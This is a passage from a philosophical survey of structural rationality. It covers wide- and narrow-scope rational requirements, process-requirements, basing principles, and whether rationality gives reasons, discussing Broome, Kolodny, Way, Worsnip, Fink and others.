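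Heinzelmann reports that Broome told her he accepts that in some situations a person cannot be rational, and that he does not think this undermines his view. She objects that the theory then offers no guidance, because it counts the dieter as irrational whether she politely declines dessert or smears it in her host's face. This comparison is unfair, because the theory is about how attitudes fit together and was never meant to judge manners. The theory could also include the advice to satisfy as many requirements as possible, although Heinzelmann points out that this advice might itself run into conflicts.

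### Misleading evidence about rationality

A harder challenge comes from people whose evidence misleads them about rationality itself. In *Embracing Incoherence*, Field describes two students whose teacher presents persuasive arguments for a false theory of what people ought to believe. Andy dismisses the theory as silly and ignores the arguments, so his beliefs stay true and coherent. Anna studies the arguments, finds no flaw and accepts the theory, but she finds the beliefs it recommends too implausible to adopt. She therefore lacks beliefs that she thinks she ought to have, which violates a version of Enkrasia for belief. Field thinks that Anna has nonetheless reasoned better than Andy.

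In Field's view, Anna should be incoherent. She should believe what her evidence supports, including the false theory, and also comply with the true requirements, which forbid following it. These demands conflict only if coherence is also required. Hughes (2017), in *Dilemmic Epistemology*, holds that requirements on belief can genuinely conflict, so that a person does wrong whatever she believes. Field objects that this leaves Anna with no acceptable option and cannot explain why incoherence is sometimes useful. For example, a conspiracy theorist who believes a news report that contradicts his other beliefs, and is puzzled by it, may be on the way to correcting them.

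Field considers three ways to defend coherence. Sophie Horowitz treats some cases of misleading evidence as exceptions to a rule that usually holds, but Field replies that cases like Anna's may be common, at least among philosophers. Others, including Michael Titelbaum, argue that people always have grounds to dismiss misleading evidence about what rationality requires. If so, nobody could be rationally mistaken about rationality, which is hard to believe of a student facing a skilled teacher. Alex Worsnip separates the demands of evidence from those of coherence, as one might separate morality from prudence. Field finds this division ad hoc, because both demands concern whether beliefs are rational.

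Worsnip's reply is the most promising of the three. We already have grounds to distinguish well-supported beliefs from beliefs that fit together, thanks to examples that don't involve misleading evidence about rationality, such as the brothers Tom and Tim. Anna's beliefs are well supported but don't fit together. She is more reasonable than Andy overall, but her incoherence may still be a fault. The comparison does show that this fault may be purely structural, and that removing it by ignoring good arguments would make her worse in another respect.

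### If requirements are not oughts

The derivation above used O, "it ought to be that", for what rationality requires. In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) acknowledges that when he wrote this way, he assumed that people ought to do whatever rationality requires, because rationality requires it. He has since dropped that assumption. Without it, the first two lines are claims that rationality requires the guest to satisfy certain conditionals, and it no longer follows that the guest ought to give up one of his beliefs.

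It may not even follow that rationality requires him to. In *Requirements*, Broome distinguishes two meanings of "rationality requires". In one, rationality is a source of rules, like the law, and requires only what is among its rules. Inheritance fails for such sources. If prudence requires you to post a letter, inheritance implies that prudence requires you to post it or burn it, so you could meet a requirement of prudence by burning it. In the other meaning, rationality is a property of people, and it requires whatever is necessary for having that property. Aggregation and inheritance both hold in this sense. So the guest cannot be fully rational while he has both beliefs, and he must be breaking some rule, but there need not be a rule against that particular pair. Heinzelmann argues that Broome's account commits him to a specific rule against believing that you are in a dilemma, and she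 reports that he has accepted one, though on the source reading he did not have to.

Axiom D is also no longer guaranteed to hold, since a source of requirements can issue inconsistent rules, as legislatures sometimes do. Broome therefore needs a separate argument that rationality's requirements are consistent. He says we should expect rationality to require someone in an irrational state to get out of it. The guest can get out only by dropping a belief, but under narrow-scope requirements, which Niko Kolodny defends as rules for the process of revising attitudes, he would be required only to form two contradictory intentions. Wide-scope requirements leave him a way to satisfy them all. The dieter could not satisfy them all if her evidence also required her to keep both of her beliefs. Even then, it would not follow that she both ought and ought not to intend to have dessert, because rationality's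 requirements would no longer determine what she ought to do.

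## Which of the clashing attitudes must change

On Broome's account, the wedding guest can escape his conflict by dropping either belief. Other clashes seem to have a right way out and a wrong one. Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, discusses a smoker who believes that she ought to quit but does not intend to. Call her Ruth, and suppose that she is able to change either attitude. She would stop being incoherent if she formed the intention, and also if she gave up the belief. Philosophers disagree about whether both changes would satisfy the requirement she is violating:

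- Wide scope: rationality requires of Ruth that, if she believes she ought to quit, she intends to quit.
- Narrow scope: if Ruth believes she ought to quit, rationality requires of her that she intends to quit.

Ruth can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by forming the intention to quit or by giving up the belief, but only forming the intention satisfies the narrow-scope one. In *The Property of Rationality*, Fink also considers the reverse requirement, which would require Ruth to give up the belief if she lacks the intention. He dismisses it because her not intending to quit is hardly evidence that she need not quit.

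The usual case for wide scope starts from beliefs that people should never have formed. Suppose a man convinces himself by wishful thinking that he ought to bet his savings on a horse. Under the narrow-scope requirement, rationality requires him to intend the bet. If he sees his mistake and drops the belief instead, it is implausible that he has failed to do something rationality required. Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, thinks this counts against narrow-scope requirements as they stand. Unlike the bootstrapping objection, this objection does not assume that people ought to do what rationality requires. A defender of narrow scope could answer that the intention to bet would fit the man's belief, and that structural rationality concerns only whether attitudes fit together. But his attitudes would fit together just as well if he dropped the belief.

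### Rules for states and rules for revising them

Kolodny's 2005 case for narrow scope begins with how people change their minds. If lightning knocked one of two inconsistent beliefs out of someone's head, the person would be in a coherent state but would not have reached it rationally. Kolodny therefore distinguishes state-requirements, which ban certain combinations of attitudes, from process-requirements, which govern how people form, keep and revise attitudes so as to avoid or leave such combinations. He was inclined to think that all requirements of rationality are process-requirements, because a ban on a state gives no guidance on what to do next.

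He also proposed that a requirement leaves a person free to resolve a clash either way only if the person can reason out of it in both directions, starting from the clashing attitudes themselves. Ruth can reason from her belief that she ought to quit to an intention to quit. She cannot reason from not intending to quit to giving up the belief, because reasoning works on the contents of attitudes and a missing intention has no content. (She could reason from the belief that she lacks the intention, but that is a further attitude, which she may not have.) By this test, Ruth is required specifically to form the intention.

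Way rejects the test, which Kolodny derives from the principle that a wide-scope requirement holds only if the person could rationally give up either of the clashing attitudes. But Ruth may know that she ought to quit, and a rational person need not be able to reason her way to giving up a belief she knows to be true. The problem is the combination of her attitudes, which can be irrational even if there is only one rational way to resolve the conflict.

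Way is willing to concede that if Ruth's belief is rational and she has no rational way to drop it, rationality requires her to form the intention. Most smokers have excellent evidence that they ought to quit, so in the ordinary case the two sides agree about what smokers should do. They still disagree about people like the gambler, whose belief is the attitude that should change.

Kolodny also restated the wide-scope view as a process-requirement, which makes the view look hopeless. On his version, Ruth must either form the intention on the basis of her belief or drop the belief on the basis of lacking the intention, and she cannot do the second by reasoning. Way answers that the requirement need only be that she form the intention or drop the belief, and that other principles can govern her grounds. Kolodny's version is also too strict about the first option, because Ruth would violate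 it if she decided to quit because smoking is ruining her lungs, rather than on the basis of her belief that she ought to quit.

Broome replied to Kolodny in 2007 that narrow-scope requirements can conflict, as they did for the wedding guest. Broome's distinction between two meanings of "rationality requires" also helps the wide-scope view. If rationality requires whatever is necessary for being rational, it does not require Ruth to intend to quit, because she could become rational by dropping the belief on good grounds. It requires her to do one or the other.

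Kolodny (2007), in *State or process requirements?*, answered that if the requirements govern states, the dispute between the wide-scope and narrow-scope views is sterile. A smoker who has never believed that she ought to quit satisfies the requirement about belief and intention on the wide-scope view, while on the narrow-scope view no such requirement applies to her, so she violates none. Kolodny thinks this is the only difference between the two views, and he takes Broome's conflicts to confirm it. On either view, the guest who has both beliefs breaks some requirement and can avoid doing so only by losing a belief.

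Kolodny thinks that scope does matter for process-requirements. Suppose that Ruth believes on Monday that she ought to quit, drops the belief on Wednesday, and has no intention to quit on Friday. If Monday's belief brings into force a narrow-scope requirement to intend by Friday to quit, Ruth violates it. Fink objects that she also violates the corresponding wide-scope requirement, which is that if she has the belief on Monday, she has the intention on Friday. He is right about these two requirements, but a defender of wide scope can choose a better wide-scope requirement. Way's version lets Ruth comply by dropping the belief on Wednesday, so under that version scope does determine whether she has complied.

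It is less certain that process-requirements exist. *Are There Process-Requirements of Rationality?* argues that nobody could satisfy a requirement whose content is a process, and that rationality requires only what people can satisfy. Schneider (2021) points out that Kolodny's argument that there is not always a reason to be rational depends on such requirements. The doubt may matter less to the dispute about scope because, as Fink observes, the requirements Kolodny states do not mention processes in their contents. They relate attitudes at one time to attitudes at another, and the question about Ruth's Wednesday arises for them too.

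### Whether scope changes who is fully rational

Broome himself thought that scope mattered less than people supposed. In 2007 he argued that it makes no difference to who is fully rational, meaning who complies with every requirement that applies to them. If Ruth has the belief but lacks the intention, she breaks both the narrow-scope requirement and the wide-scope one. Otherwise she breaks neither. So if two lists of requirements differ only in the scope of this one, the same people comply with everything on both. Kolodny concluded that the difference seemed "almost negligible", and Broome concluded that asking who is fully rational could not settle the dispute.

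Fink agrees that this is true of two lists that differ only in the scope of one requirement, although he finds an error in Broome's 2007 proof, which Broome corrected in 2013. But he denies that it supports Broome's conclusion, because changing the scope of one requirement may make another apply, and then the lists differ in more than one place. His example uses the requirement not to have contradictory beliefs and a rule he calls Safety: if rationality requires you not to have an attitude, and you believe that doing something would give you that attitude, then rationality requires you not to intend to do it.

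Suppose that Ruth has come to intend to quit and that her attitudes no longer clash. She intends to talk to Simon, a passionate smoker and a master of persuasion, even though she believes that if she does, she will at once believe that it is not the case that she ought to quit. If the ban on contradictory beliefs has narrow scope, then because she now believes she ought to quit, rationality requires her not to have the opposite belief. Safety then forbids her to intend the conversation, so she is not fully rational. If the ban has wide scope, rationality requires only that she not hold both beliefs together. It doesn't require her to lack the opposite belief, so Safety does not apply and she is fully rational. Anyone who accepts Safety can therefore decide between the two scopes by deciding whether Ruth is fully rational.

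Fink defends Safety by comparing it with morality. If someone expects that a conversation with a persuasive racist will leave him with racist beliefs, morality seems to require him not to intend to have it. The comparison is not close, because racist beliefs are bad whatever else a person believes, while the belief that Simon would give Ruth is a structural fault only if she keeps its opposite. If he persuaded her, she would presumably drop her old belief, and her beliefs would stay consistent. A more plausible rule would forbid her to intend anything she expects to leave her with both beliefs at once, and under that rule the example no longer distinguishes the two views. Fink has shown that scope could matter to who is fully rational, but his case that it does depends on Safety, which is doubtful. If Safety is correct, the natural judgment that Ruth may talk to Simon favours wide scope.

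### Dropping the belief for the wrong reason

The most familiar objection to the wide-scope view is that it treats following one's conscience and rationalising as equally good ways of satisfying the same requirement. Mark Schroeder, whom Way quotes, makes this objection, which does not depend on Kolodny's test. Ruth follows her conscience if she forms the intention to quit because she believes she ought to, but she is rationalising if she gives up the belief because she is not going to quit anyway. A similar problem arises with means and ends. Schroeder imagines Freddie, who is keen to dance and believes that he can do so only by going to a party, but does not go. Freddie could escape the clash by persuading himself that there will be no dancing at the party, but that seems a poor way out.

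Way replies that being rational takes more than satisfying a requirement. Someone can believe what the evidence supports and still be irrational, if the belief comes from wishful thinking. So whatever the scope of its requirements, a theory of rationality needs basing principles, which determine which attitudes are proper grounds for forming or dropping others. Ruth's belief that she ought to quit is a proper ground for intending to quit, but her belief that she will not quit is not a proper ground for ceasing to believe that she ought to. Rationalising would be a mistake even if she should not have had the belief she dropped, which suggests that the fault lies in her ground for dropping it.

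Way sketches two ways to explain why one ground is proper and the other is not. The first compares proper grounds to valid arguments, which never lead from truth to falsehood. If Ruth correctly believes that she ought to quit, then it is correct for her to intend to quit. But she may correctly predict that she will not quit even though she ought to, so the prediction can lead her to drop a true belief. On the second, a belief is a proper ground for changing an attitude only if what is believed would, if true, be a reason for the change. The fact that she ought to quit would be a reason to intend to quit, but the fact that she will not quit would not be a reason to doubt that she ought to.

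Schroeder anticipated a reply of this kind and argued that it turns the wide-scope view into the narrow-scope one, because if a further principle forbids Ruth to give up her belief, she can comply with everything only by forming the intention. But Way's basing principles only forbid her to give it up on bad grounds. If she discovered good evidence against the belief, she could drop it without forming the intention and violate neither these principles nor the wide-scope requirement. The basing principles also don't make the wide-scope requirement redundant. If Ruth has excellent grounds for her belief and simply doesn't form the intention, she violates the requirement without having based any attitude on bad grounds.

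Broome gives much the same reply. He adds "basing prohibitions" to his theory, one of which forbids Ruth to base a lack of belief that she ought to quit on a lack of intention to quit. Herlinde Pauer-Studer objects that this brings reasons back into a theory meant to explain rationality without them. Way's discussion partly answers this objection. The reasons for which Ruth drops a belief are facts about her psychology, whether or not anything really counts in favour of dropping it, so a ban on dropping it for certain reasons need not mention what really counts. But the objection does apply to Way's second explanation, which identifies proper grounds by asking what would be a reason for what. Broome can avoid the objection by keeping the prohibition without that explanation, but he then needs another explanation of why rationality prohibits this basis and allows others. Way's first explanation,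 in terms of correctness, may suit him better.

### Speaking narrowly about wide requirements

Ordinary speech seems to favour the narrow-scope view. A friend might tell Ruth, "You think you ought to quit, so it would be irrational not to decide to", and this sounds like a demand for the intention alone. Broome can say, as he does about the parachute, that speakers mean the whole conditional and the word order is misleading. Worsnip (2015), in *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers*, thinks it is becoming clear that such claims do not have that meaning. He also does not want to say that ordinary speakers are massively mistaken, so he separates what makes the claims true from what they mean. On his view, the fundamental requirements have wide scope, but the meaning of "requires", like that of "must" and "have to", depends on context.

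In the standard version of such a semantics, someone "must" do something if they do it in the best of the possibilities that the conversation leaves open. When Ruth's friend mentions her belief, the participants take it as settled that she has it. In every remaining possibility where she satisfies the wide-scope requirement, she intends to quit, so what the friend says is true. This doesn't show what rationality would require if her belief were open to question.

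Worsnip's proposal removes an argument for narrow scope without relying on a strained reading of English sentences, but it does not by itself answer Schroeder. If context were all that mattered, the friend could just as well treat the missing intention as settled and tell Ruth, "You don't intend to quit, so rationality requires you to stop thinking that you ought to." That sounds wrong. One explanation, based on the basing principles, is that only the first remark describes a step Ruth could properly take on the ground it mentions.

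### A hybrid view

Demircioglu thinks that the two camps disagree about what structural rationality is. If it consists only in having coherent attitudes, the wide-scope view follows, because either change would make Ruth coherent. The narrow-scope view makes sense only if it also matters how she becomes coherent. He argues that both ideas are correct. Schroeder grants that Freddie is more rational at the time once he has talked himself out of the dancing, but denies that doing so was rationally permissible. Demircioglu finds this very odd, since a move that makes someone more rational must have something in its favor.

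Demircioglu explains why the route matters by appealing to what people expect of one another. Someone who fears snakes will normally show it when a snake appears, and someone who believes that she ought to quit will normally form the intention to quit. People who do not act in ways that fit the character of their attitudes become hard to understand, and Demircioglu counts this as a failure of structural rationality. A missing intention creates no such expectation. If Ruth does not intend to quit today, nobody concludes from this that she won't come to believe tomorrow that she ought to.

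So Ruth is under two requirements, to be coherent and to act in a way that fits her attitudes. Forming the intention satisfies both and makes her fully rational in the structural sense, while dropping the belief satisfies only the first and makes her partially rational. Demircioglu compares the second outcome to a team winning a match it could have won more spectacularly. When someone holds two contradictory beliefs, neither belief takes priority, and dropping either makes the person fully rational.

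The distinction between partial and full rationality explains why dropping the belief can seem both an improvement and a mistake. But if Ruth drops her belief because a doctor shows her that it is mistaken, Demircioglu's account still ranks this below forming the intention, although she has done nothing that calls for criticism. Way's account fits the cases better, since it counts her as at fault only when she drops the belief for a bad reason. The appeal to expectations is also too broad. We would not expect a man with a phobia of snakes to stay calm in front of one, but if he does, he may be brave rather than irrational.

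### Support and opposition in place of requirements

Fogal and Risberg object that a list of prohibitions cannot explain why some attitudes support one another. They replace requirements with what they call structural pressure. A person's attitudes support or oppose further attitudes to varying degrees, and other attitudes can outweigh or undermine this pressure. Ruth's belief that she ought to quit smoking supports an intention to quit. Together with her belief that she cannot both quit and carry on, it opposes an intention to carry on.

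Fogal and Risberg suggest finding out what some attitudes support by imagining that the person had decisive reasons for them and asking what else those reasons would support. If Ruth had decisive reasons to believe that she ought to quit, those reasons would also strongly support her intending to quit. So her belief puts similarly strong structural pressure on her to form the intention, even if she has no good reason for the belief. This pressure comes from the belief alone and is not itself a reason to quit.

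This accounts for the direction that Kolodny and Schroeder wanted to capture. The belief supports the intention, but the absence of an intention is not an attitude, so it does not oppose the belief. It also describes the gambler better than a narrow-scope requirement does. His belief puts some pressure on him to intend the bet, but his other beliefs, about the horse and his mortgage, may put more pressure on him not to. The drawback is that Ruth's fault becomes less definite. Broome held that something is always wrong with a person in her state, whereas Fogal and Risberg say it is not obvious that someone is irrational merely because she lacks an attitude that her other attitudes support.

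Their account also allows the direction to vary from one clash to another. The runner who intends to stay in bed also intends to run and believes that running requires getting up. Together with that belief, each intention opposes the other. But the two intentions do not oppose the belief, since even decisive reasons for running and for staying in bed would not be evidence that he can run without getting up. He can therefore give up either intention on the basis of his other attitudes, but not the belief. A wide-scope ban on the combination treats all three attitudes alike unless a basing principle is added. In the fruit-eater's case, any two of the preferences oppose the third equally, so the cycle itself gives no basis for choosing which one to give up.

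## Whether anyone ought to be coherent

In *Rationality and Normativity*, Brunero asks whether people always have a reason to do what rationality requires. They may have no reason to follow other requirements, such as fashion's rule against wearing socks with sandals or Catholicism's rule that people attend Mass on Sundays. If someone learned that his beliefs were inconsistent and replied "So what?", we would find this odd, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the reply.

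The doubt about whether people have reason to be rational mainly concerns structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's beliefs, intentions and other attitudes. If a man refuses a vaccine because he has miscalculated the risks, the danger of illness is a reason to think again. If two of his beliefs conflict, he may have evidence against one of them, but it is less obvious that he has any further reason to make them consistent.

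### Strong, medium and weak normativity

In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome distinguishes three claims, in which "doing" something includes believing it, intending it or satisfying a conditional:

- Strong normativity: necessarily, if rationality requires you to do something, you ought to do it because rationality requires it.
- Medium normativity: necessarily, if rationality requires you to do something, that fact is a reason for you to do it.
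- Weak normativity: necessarily, if rationality requires you to do something, there is a reason for you to do it, but the requirement itself need not be the reason.

Suppose believing a contradiction would prevent a war. If strong normativity is true, you ought not to believe it, no matter what the belief would prevent. If only medium normativity is true, the rational requirement of consistency counts against believing it, but preventing the war may matter more. Broome expects such conflicts to be rare, because morality and prudence seldom concern how a person's attitudes fit together.

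Broome assumed strong normativity in 1999 but later dropped it. He now leaves open whether anyone ought to satisfy the conditionals that rationality requires, or has any reason to. The host who intends to open the wine but does not intend to fetch the corkscrew is still irrational, but it no longer follows that she is not as she ought to be.

Many philosophers think that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons, which would seem to establish weak normativity. Broome objects that salmonella in a fish is a reason not to eat it, but a diner who has no sign of the salmonella can eat the fish without being irrational. Rationality may instead consist in responding to the reasons that people believe they have. But people can be wrong about their reasons, so this would not show that there is a real reason to do whatever rationality requires.

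### Whether being rational is useful

Broome thinks that if people have reason to be rational, this is probably because being rational helps them to do and believe what they ought. But it doesn't always help. Suppose you ought to sell your car but believe that you ought not to. If you intend to do what you believe you ought to do, as rationality requires, you will probably keep the car.

It is more plausible that people ought to have the rational faculty, meaning the dispositions and abilities that lead them to satisfy many of rationality's requirements. Someone who was rational except when it would have bad results would do even better, but Broome assumes that no human mind could work like that, since the exceptions would depend on complicated facts about the outside world. He also imagines a "quirky" world in which people who believe whatever comes into their heads succeed and rational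 people fail. People there seemingly would not be obliged to have the rational faculty, which suggests that if we ought to have it, that is because it is useful.

Even if you ought to have the faculty, you may not have a reason to satisfy each requirement it leads you to satisfy. If you ought to take a drug for a serious disease and the drug makes you unsteady on your feet, that does not give you a reason to be unsteady. Satisfying the requirement about the car could likewise be an unwelcome side effect of a faculty worth having.

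Broome also considers arguing that you ought to be fully rational, which logically entails satisfying every requirement. But you may not always have a reason to do what is entailed by something you ought to do. Perhaps you ought to buy a can of paint and decorate the kitchen, but if you are never going to decorate, buying the paint may be pointless. Broome puts little weight on this doubt, since standard deontic logic supports the inference. He mainly objects that he cannot see why you ought to be fully rational. Nobody could be, and if we may imagine impossible minds, the most successful one would break the requirement in the car case.

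He therefore finds neither proof nor disproof that rationality gives people reasons, but he is inclined to believe medium normativity. He compares this with morality, where it seems certain that when morality requires something, that is a reason to do it, though nobody has found a convincing explanation of why. In the meantime, he suggests that calling people irrational can be fair criticism even if they had no reason to satisfy the requirement they broke, because breaking it is evidence that they lack a faculty they ought to have.

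### Kolodny's scepticism

Niko Kolodny concludes that there is no general reason to be rational. He argues, among other things, that narrow-scope requirements would lead to bootstrapping if they gave reasons, but this argument does not apply to Broome's wide-scope requirements.

His other doubts apply whatever the scope. Coherence does not always bring about anything good. In Brunero's example, someone believes that he ought to exercise, but his doctor has rightly forbidden it. Deciding to exercise would make him coherent, but it would harm him. It is also hard to believe that coherence is good in itself, as friendship and pleasure are, and Kolodny suspects that people who value it for its own sake are making a fetish of "psychic tidiness". People also don't usually think about coherence when they deliberate. Way (2022), in a review of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, describes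 the worry that someone deciding whether to believe something thinks about the evidence for it, not about whether the belief would make them coherent.

Kolodny's 2005 article also explains why there seems to be a reason to be rational. He traces the pressure people feel to the reasons they think they have. Ruth, the smoker who believes she ought to quit, thinks she has a decisive reason to quit, so it seems to her that she must. She is moved by the apparent reason to quit, such as the danger to her lungs, and not by a further reason to make her attitudes fit together. If her belief is false, she feels the same pressure, but there may be no reason behind it.

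This is a good explanation of Ruth's case, but it works less well when people regard their ends as optional. Brunero gives the example of a professor who intends to improve his department's webpage, which would be worthwhile but is not his duty. Suppose he has good evidence that he must contact technical support at once to do it, and that he will not contact them unless he intends to, but he has no such intention. He does not think he has a decisive reason to improve the page, so he need not think he has one to contact technical support. Yet he is means-end incoherent, and something seems wrong.

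### Whether incoherence guarantees another mistake

Kolodny later offered a different explanation, which Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have developed. They think that anyone with incoherent attitudes must have gone against their reasons somewhere. Ruth believes she ought to quit but does not intend to. If her evidence adequately supports the belief, she ought to intend to quit, and if it does not, she ought not to have the belief, so she has made a mistake either way. On this view, philosophers have noticed that some particular attitude must be at fault and have wrongly inferred that there is a separate rule against the combination.

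The professor is a counterexample. His intention is permissible, since improving the page is a good thing to do. His evidence supports his belief about technical support. Since he has no duty to improve the page, he has no duty to contact anyone, so he makes no mistake in not intending to. A defender might reply that he ought either to see the project through or to drop it. But that is a claim about how his attitudes should be combined, and the defender's view was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

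Brunero adds two cases adapted from Kant, in which a physician intends to heal a patient and a murderer intends to poison a victim. Both are distracted, and neither intends to prepare what he knows he will need. They seem to share a defect, but if we look only at the reasons for each attitude, we find different mistakes. The physician lacks an intention he ought to have, while the murderer has an end he ought not to have. A requirement to intend the means explains what they have in common, and why the murderer makes a second mistake in addition to having a bad end.

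### Whether rationality is the same as responding to reasons

For Kiesewetter and Lord, the guarantee is part of a larger theory that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons. In *Rationality versus normativity*, Broome (2021) argues that this theory cannot be right, because a person's rationality depends only on their mind, while whether they do as they ought also depends on the world.

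Broome supports the claim that rationality depends only on the mind with the example of a glass that holds either gin or petrol. Suppose two drinkers have the same mental states, and each intends to drink what looks like gin. If one glass holds petrol, that drinker has a strong reason not to drink, but the two are equally rational. To show that oughts are different, Broome imagines that you ought to insure your house. You fill in the form and pay the premium. In one version, this gives you insurance. In another, the small print excludes houses with cedar-shingle roofs like yours, and you never find out because there is never a fire. Your mind is the same in both versions, but you have done what you ought to do only in the first.

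Lord rejects the claim about rationality. He adds to the example an authoritative card in front of the drinker that states what is in the glass. If the glass contains petrol and the drinker does not read the card, Lord thinks the drinker is irrational, because he could easily have known of a decisive reason not to drink. Broome replies that if ignoring the card is irrational, it is just as irrational when the card says "gin". The example therefore does not show two people with the same mind who differ in rationality.

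Kiesewetter instead holds that what you ought to do depends on your mind, because only reasons within your evidence count. Suppose you are hunting a murderer and see someone disappear behind a tree. The fact that someone disappeared there is a reason to believe that the murderer is behind the tree. Kiesewetter says that if you only seem to see this, the appearance is an equally strong reason. Broome changes the example so that you know nobody else is nearby, but you have a fairly reliable report that the murderer is in a distant city. The fact that someone disappeared behind the tree would then prove that the murderer is there, but given the report, the mere appearance would not, so the two reasons are not equally strong. Kiesewetter could answer that someone who knows that a person disappeared is in a different mental state from someone who only seems to see it. Broome finds this view of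 the mind unappealing, but some philosophers accept it.

Kiesewetter replies in *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness*, where he continues to defend the claim that how well people respond to their reasons depends on their minds alone. In *Rationality and Responsibility*, Schmidt questions Broome's assumption that the dispute is about the ordinary use of "rational", and argues that it is about a use tied to praise and blame. That may make little difference to the gin and petrol case, since it would be strange to blame one drinker more than the other.

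Broome's argument refutes the claim that being rational is the same as doing everything one ought to do, because what one ought to do includes acts such as insuring a house. It is weaker against a version of the claim limited to attitudes and to reasons that depend on how things appear. Fogal and Worsnip go further and argue that structural rationality is not responsiveness to any kind of reasons. Their example of two brothers, Tom and Tim, supports this, because Tim's beliefs fit his evidence less well than Tom's but are more consistent. Neither argument shows that rationality gives no reasons, and Broome allows that it may give some.

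### Combinations that are off limits

Worsnip accepts that people rarely think about coherence when they decide what to believe or do, but he thinks coherence affects which options they consider. Someone planning an evening, for example, makes one decision about whether to drink and whether to drive, rather than two separate ones. Worsnip argues that if a combination of attitudes is incoherent, that is a reason to treat it as off limits in deliberation and to choose among the coherent combinations.

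The professor should therefore consider only whether to do both things, improving the page and contacting technical support, or neither. He can then choose between these options on their merits without thinking about coherence again. He has a reason to deliberate this way even though the project is optional, so this view avoids the problem that Kiesewetter and Lord face. But because the reason is about how to deliberate, it is less clear what he has a reason to do if he has forgotten about technical support and is not deliberating.

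Way suggests that the professor's deliberation may have a simpler explanation. Someone considering a conference in Auckland does not consider attending it without flying, because that is impossible. Similarly, if the page cannot be improved without technical support, that fact seems reason enough not to plan on improving it without that support. But the professor's belief could be false, and then there would be no such fact. Way says that the belief would still give him a subjective reason, but Worsnip can give the same explanation whether the belief is true or false.

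Way himself prefers to say that the incoherence of a combination is a reason against having it, and that there will plausibly be no reasons for having it. This would bring back something close to Broome's 1999 view. The contradictory belief that prevents a war is an obvious challenge, since preventing a war seems to be a powerful reason to have the belief. Way would probably have to say that it is a reason to make yourself have the belief, rather than a reason to believe the contradiction.

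Another objection to Worsnip concerns people who cannot do everything right. Daoust's *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* describes someone who knows that a claim has a probability of 0.6 but cannot bring her confidence in it below 0.8. Suppose the claim is that it will rain. To be coherent, she must have a confidence of 0.2 that it will not rain. But the probability of no rain is 0.4, so her confidence in that should be 0.4 if she wants to be accurate.

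We can check this with the Brier score, which penalises each degree of confidence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Her expected penalty for the claim that it will rain is 0.6(0.2)² + 0.4(0.8)² = 0.28. For the claim that it will not rain, the expected penalty is also 0.28 if her confidence is 0.2, but only 0.24 if it is 0.4. Her total is 0.56 if she is coherent and 0.52 if she is not, so she would be mistaken to refuse to consider the incoherent option.

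Worsnip says only that considering such an option makes deliberation faulty "to that extent", so he could reply that accuracy outweighs coherence here. But the example shows that people who cannot correct one attitude may do worse by making the others fit it. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) proposes that coherence may have no normative significance on its own but may matter as part of a whole that includes norms such as responding to the evidence. If the forecaster's confidence levels all matched the true probabilities, they would be coherent, but she gains nothing from making them coherent while one of them is wrong. The proposal is attractive, but it does not establish medium normativity, the view that every requirement of rationality always gives a reason.

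### Incoherence as a sign of bad dispositions

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio denies that there are any structural requirements. In her view, typical incoherent people go wrong by showing bad dispositions. She compares them to a lifeguard candidate whose prospective employer secretly puts him in a realistic simulation. He sees what looks like a drowning swimmer and does nothing. Nobody is drowning, so he has no reason to jump in, but he still fails the test. No human could reliably respond to real emergencies while ignoring perfect imitations of them, so his disposition would also lead him to ignore swimmers who really were drowning.

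Lasonen-Aarnio applies this to means and ends by assuming that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever is necessary for it. Competent people meet these obligations by extending their intentions from their ends to the means they believe necessary. They inevitably also do this when their ends are bad or their beliefs are false. The distracted murderer is therefore incompetent in the same way as the distracted physician, even though the murderer's incompetence may save a life. This develops Broome's idea that irrationality is evidence of a defective faculty, and it explains what the two men have in common without assuming that both have broken a rule.

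The professor is again a harder case, because his disposition might lead him to abandon only optional projects and never a duty. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that a decision can change what someone ought to do. If a cook has equally good reasons to make lentil soup and pasta, she ought to make one of them, which requires choosing one and sticking to it. So once she has chosen soup, she ought to make soup. But it seems she could still switch to pasta without fault, as long as she makes dinner. Lasonen-Aarnio's account works well if the professor's lapse reflects a general failure to follow through, but it is less convincing if he lapses only with optional projects.

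### Attitudes that cannot all succeed

Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, explains incoherence without mentioning reasons or competence. He starts from the idea that attitudes have aims. A belief succeeds only if it is true, and an intention succeeds only if the person carries it out. Two contradictory beliefs are irrational because they cannot both succeed. To deal with means and ends, Fink also takes into account which attitudes the person has and lacks. For the professor, this gives:

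1. He improves the page. (His intention succeeds only if this is true.)
2. He improves the page only if he intends to contact technical support. (His belief succeeds only if this is true.)
3. He does not intend to contact technical support. (This is the attitude he lacks.)

The first two statements imply that he intends to contact technical support, which contradicts the third. So as long as he lacks that intention, either his intention to improve the page will fail or his belief is false. This is true whether or not he has a duty to improve the page, and the same explanation applies to the physician and the murderer. Fink's account handles this case better than its rivals do.

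It needs some limits, because a single attitude can also be impossible to satisfy. Someone might intend to be married to a bachelor without the logical ability to see that this is impossible. Fink therefore adds that the contradiction must follow by a logically valid inference, that the person must be able to detect it using their full logical abilities, and that they must have no justified belief that it is true. The last condition exempts philosophers who have come to accept, through careful argument, that some contradictions are true.

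The preface paradox is a more serious problem. A careful historian believes every claim in her book, but she also believes that at least one of them is false, because long books nearly always contain errors. Her beliefs cannot all be true, and she can see this, but each is well supported. Fink would have to say that she is not fully rational, although it is hard to see what she should do differently.

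Even if Fink is right about what incoherence is, his account does not show that anyone has a reason to avoid it. It would be better if the murderer's intention failed. The fact that his attitudes cannot all succeed seems to give him no reason to prepare the poison or to change his mind. His victim's life gives him a reason to change his mind, but that reason has nothing to do with coherence.

Fink also applies his account to cyclic preferences. If the fruit-eater's preferences are desires, he assumes that each succeeds only if the preferred fruit has more of some quality, such as goodness. For all of them to succeed, strawberries would have to be better than apples, apples better than cherries, and cherries better than strawberries. His explanation therefore depends on the assumption that "better than" cannot go round in a circle, which some philosophers reject. If her preferences are instead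 plans for choosing between each pair, they can all succeed as long as she never eats any of the fruit, so Fink has to add that she intends or expects to eat some.

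## Whether rational preferences must be transitive

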